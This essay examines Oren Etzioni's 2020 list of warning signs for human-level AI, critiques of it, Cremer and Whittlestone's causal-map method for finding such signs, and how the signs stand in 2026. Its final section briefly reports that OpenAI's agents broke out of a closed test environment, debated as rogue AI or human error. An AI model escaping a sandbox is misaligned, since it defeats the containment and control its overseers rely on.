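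In a forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, Aryeh Englander (2020) made the related point that developers might have the capabilities needed for driverless cars and AI doctors but be unable to deploy them because of safety concerns. In that case the achievement would come first, as Etzioni expected, but outsiders might not recognise it. This is a good reason to watch for capability as well as deployment.

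Englander also argued that by the time self-driving cars and AI doctors are in practical use, their makers will already have had to solve limited versions of the AI safety problem. This partly supports Etzioni's premise of ample time, because some of the preparation would be finished when the sign appeared. But Englander left open whether those solutions would work for much more capable systems. A self-driving car that can't handle a situation can usually stop and call for help, though even that caused trouble during San Francisco's power cut. It is much less clear what the equivalent would be for software that can act on many computers at once.

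A more fundamental objection is that human-level AI may not be a recognisable event. The essay *AGI is not a milestone* contrasts it with the first nuclear weapon, which was obvious from its explosion and had an immediate impact. The essay argues that AI has no single capability threshold of similar importance, and that its effects depend on how people use it over many years. If so, it makes little sense to ask what will come just before human-level AI. But the essay also rejects the idea of a critical point after which people can no longer stay in control, so it supports Etzioni's calm even though it undermines his list of warning signs.

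Etzioni also argued for waiting by accusing the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others of a modern Pascal's wager, in which a huge possible loss justifies acting on a minuscule probability. The critic replied that the probability isn't minuscule, and that people buy insurance against less likely events. Etzioni's own premises don't imply a minuscule probability either. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a sign will come first, 90% sure that people will recognise it and 90% sure that enough time will remain. If these judgements are independent, the probability that waiting is safe is only 73%.

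### Cremer and Whittlestone's method

Etzioni chose his signs himself and gave little argument for the order of events. Cremer and Whittlestone, who cite his article, proposed a way for a group to find such signs and make its reasoning explicit. First, experts name the milestones between current AI and some event of concern. Next, they draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. Finally, they look for the canaries, which are milestones that have many outgoing arrows or are bottlenecks on the only route to something important.

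For the first step, they recommend asking people only about subjects those people know. A machine-learning researcher has no special knowledge of the route to human-level AI, but knows what current methods can't do. A psychologist can name human abilities that machines lack. The organisers can then turn each limitation into a milestone.

Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated this with AI that matches an average adult on the cognitive skills needed for economically relevant tasks. They used interviews with 25 experts from fields such as computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience to identify 34 limitations of deep learning. Driving and diagnosis are not among them, because the experts named underlying abilities, such as causal reasoning, rather than jobs.

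One part of the resulting diagram concerns flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge in a form that a system can retrieve, reuse and update. An arrow leads into it from compact representations, because a system can't remember everything it has seen in full detail. Five arrows lead out:

| Flexible memory would help a system to | Reason for the arrow |
|---|---|
| Reinterpret old data | It has to retrieve what it stored and change it |
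| Learn from data that keep changing | It has to correct earlier knowledge as new data arrive |
| Learn continually | It has to add knowledge over time and still find the old |
| Act where rewards come long after actions | It has to remember what it did and revise its plans |
| Reason by analogy | It has to compare a new case with stored ones |

Medical software might treat a patient for tiredness in January and learn in June that she has a kidney disease. To use the diagnosis properly, it would have to recall the January visit, reconsider what caused the tiredness and treat the next similar patient differently. A system without flexible memory might pass a medical exam and still fail at this, which is why the diagram lists memory as a canary. The other two candidates are the ability to infer things that a scene doesn't show, such as another person's intentions, and representations that separate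 the parts of an input and attach symbols to them, as algebra does with x.

The method has had very little testing. Experts supplied the limitations, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows alone and call the map "far from definitive". When a book reprinted their paper in 2024, they still wrote that future work had to test the method in practice. A proper test would have a diverse group draw the map, record its predictions and check them some years later.

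AI progress since 2021 provides a rough check on the map, which shows symbol-like representations underpinning both grammar and mathematical reasoning. Language models now write grammatically, and in July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Yet researchers still disagree about whether language models have such representations. Either the models developed them without researchers being sure of it, or they gained these abilities in a way the map doesn't show. In both cases this canary failed as a warning. The arrows from flexible memory have held up better. In his 2025 interview, Karpathy named the lack of continual learning as one reason AI agents could not yet replace employees.

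Underlying abilities like these are harder to observe than a driverless taxi. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that developers could use a good map of what AI still lacks to decide what to work on, a risk that Etzioni's list mostly avoids. They also concede that one breakthrough might quickly lead to others, and suggest adding estimates of timing to the map. Etzioni assumed that the gap would be long.

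### How the four signs stand in late 2026

| Sign | Etzioni's threshold | Position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Turing test | A substantive dialogue on a rich topic | Reached, probably by 2023 | Chatbots can discuss medicine or history at length and resolve an ambiguous "it" |
| Formulating learning problems | Software decides what to learn, labels the data and defines success | Partly reached | Software has done each of these in research projects, but within goals that people set |
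| Self-driving cars | Human-level driving, beyond limited deployment | Not reached | Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile, but drive only in certain areas and with remote assistance |
| AI doctors | Roughly a human doctor's full range of work | Not reached | Software outscores doctors on written cases, but treats patients without prior review only for narrow tasks |

Whether driverless cars have reached human level depends on what "human-level" means. If it means injuring no more people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets, Waymo reached it some time ago. But Etzioni explicitly distinguished reducing accidents from human-level driving, so he presumably meant that a car should handle roughly the range of places and situations that a competent driver can. A service that California can bar from its freeways over construction zones doesn't meet that standard.

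The sign about learning problems is the hardest to score, because different systems achieved different parts of it. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic had a language model compare pairs of answers against written principles, and used its choices as training labels. In 2023 researchers at Nvidia and several universities had GPT-4 write reward functions, the formulas that tell a simulated robot how well it is doing. These worked better than human-written ones on 83% of the tasks. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI had a system propose machine-learning research questions, run the experiments and write up the results. The company submitted three of the system's papers to a conference workshop, where reviewers scored one highly enough for acceptance.

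AI systems can now do some of the work of setting up their own learning problems, but people had told these systems which principles to apply, which skill the robot should learn and which field to study. Etzioni's example of human learning began with a motive: a teenager wants to drive so that she can be independent of her parents. It is unclear from his article whether software must also have its own motive for the sign to count. The critic agreed with him in 2020 that this sign was probably more than ten years away. That estimate now looks too cautious for everything except the motive.

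### Language models overtook the cars

AI's ability to converse improved much faster than Etzioni expected. A reader of the *Response* pointed out that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had already raised the best language-model score on Winograd schemas from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people. Three months after Etzioni's article, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored about 88%, although some of the test sentences had appeared in its training data.

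In October 2020 Etzioni told Stanford HAI that GPT-3 could not understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does. To impress him, a program would first have to do well on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the essay. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 1410 out of 1600 on the exam, which no longer had an essay. By 2025 a general-purpose model could solve most of Microsoft's difficult medical cases. Driverless taxis have also spread, but their deployment is still too limited to count as one of Etzioni's warning signs.

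Even passing the full Turing test no longer seems to mark the arrival of human-level AI. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, people chatted by text with a human and a machine for five minutes and had to say which was which. They took GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a particular personality, for the human 73% of the time. By the wording of Etzioni's article, this result meant that human-level AI had arrived. But he had told Stanford that such short tests measure human gullibility, and that a true test would have to be careful and comprehensive. His distinction is reasonable, but it means that a sign he considered unmistakable needs interpretation.

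This order of events doesn't refute the list. Etzioni claimed that recognisable achievements would precede human-level AI, and at least one of them probably has. He never said the four would arrive in the order he listed them, though he does seem to have expected cars to come early. In an earlier Xconomy article, *Artificial Intelligence, Today and in 2035, Still Not Human-Level Smart*, he predicted that driving in Seattle would be a hobby by 2035, and said that computers did not "have a shot" at problems that people can't formulate. Moravec's paradox suggests why the order could easily be different.

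Etzioni used the list mainly to reassure people, but the absence of a sign is reassuring only if the sign would probably have come before human-level AI. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving by some date. In 2020 she thinks human-level driving has a 90% chance of arriving by an earlier deadline if human-level AI will arrive by that date, and a 30% chance if it won't. If the deadline passes without such driving, her forecast falls from 20% to about 3%. After seeing language models advance faster than driverless cars, she lowers the 90% to 40%, because she now thinks AI might reach human level in other ways before it can drive as well as a person. The same absence would then lower her forecast only to 18%. These invented numbers illustrate how the list could remain defensible as a set of warnings while losing most of its value as reassurance.

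Etzioni also wrote of what would happen "if and when a canary 'collapses'", so a single sign should be enough to start preparations. On that reading, the warning came by about 2023, and the absence of the other two signs is no reason for comfort. His premise that there would be ample time is now being tested, but the result won't be known until human-level AI arrives or people agree that it has. They are not close to agreeing. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that in 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought his company was 70% to 80% of the way there. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said AGI had already arrived, by a rather modest definition, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the idea that it was close rested on a confusion.

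### What Etzioni has said since

In October 2020 Etzioni told Stanford HAI that the canaries "haven't yet fallen", but that this was no reason for complacency. He did not mention the list in his 2026 remarks in GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom*, but they suggest how he might defend the view that few of the signs have appeared. He called AI agents "power tools, but still tools", and complained that an agent can save an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. "We haven't achieved artificial reliability," he said. That is a fair objection to saying the AI doctor or the human-level driver has arrived, since both jobs depend on reliability, but a weaker one for the conversation sign, because a substantive dialogue can contain mistakes.

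By October 2026, Etzioni was debating the kind of precaution he had expected people to design after a warning. *Etzioni on AI* (Etzioni, 2026) describes his debate with the physicist Max Tegmark, whose book he had cited in 2020 as an example of excessive alarm. They disagreed about whether that summer's breakout by OpenAI's agents from a closed test environment was rogue AI or human error. But they agreed that AI companies cannot be left to regulate themselves, and that an AI system should get only the access it needs. Etzioni still had to argue for limiting access, one of the simplest safeguards available, more than three years after the first sign probably appeared.
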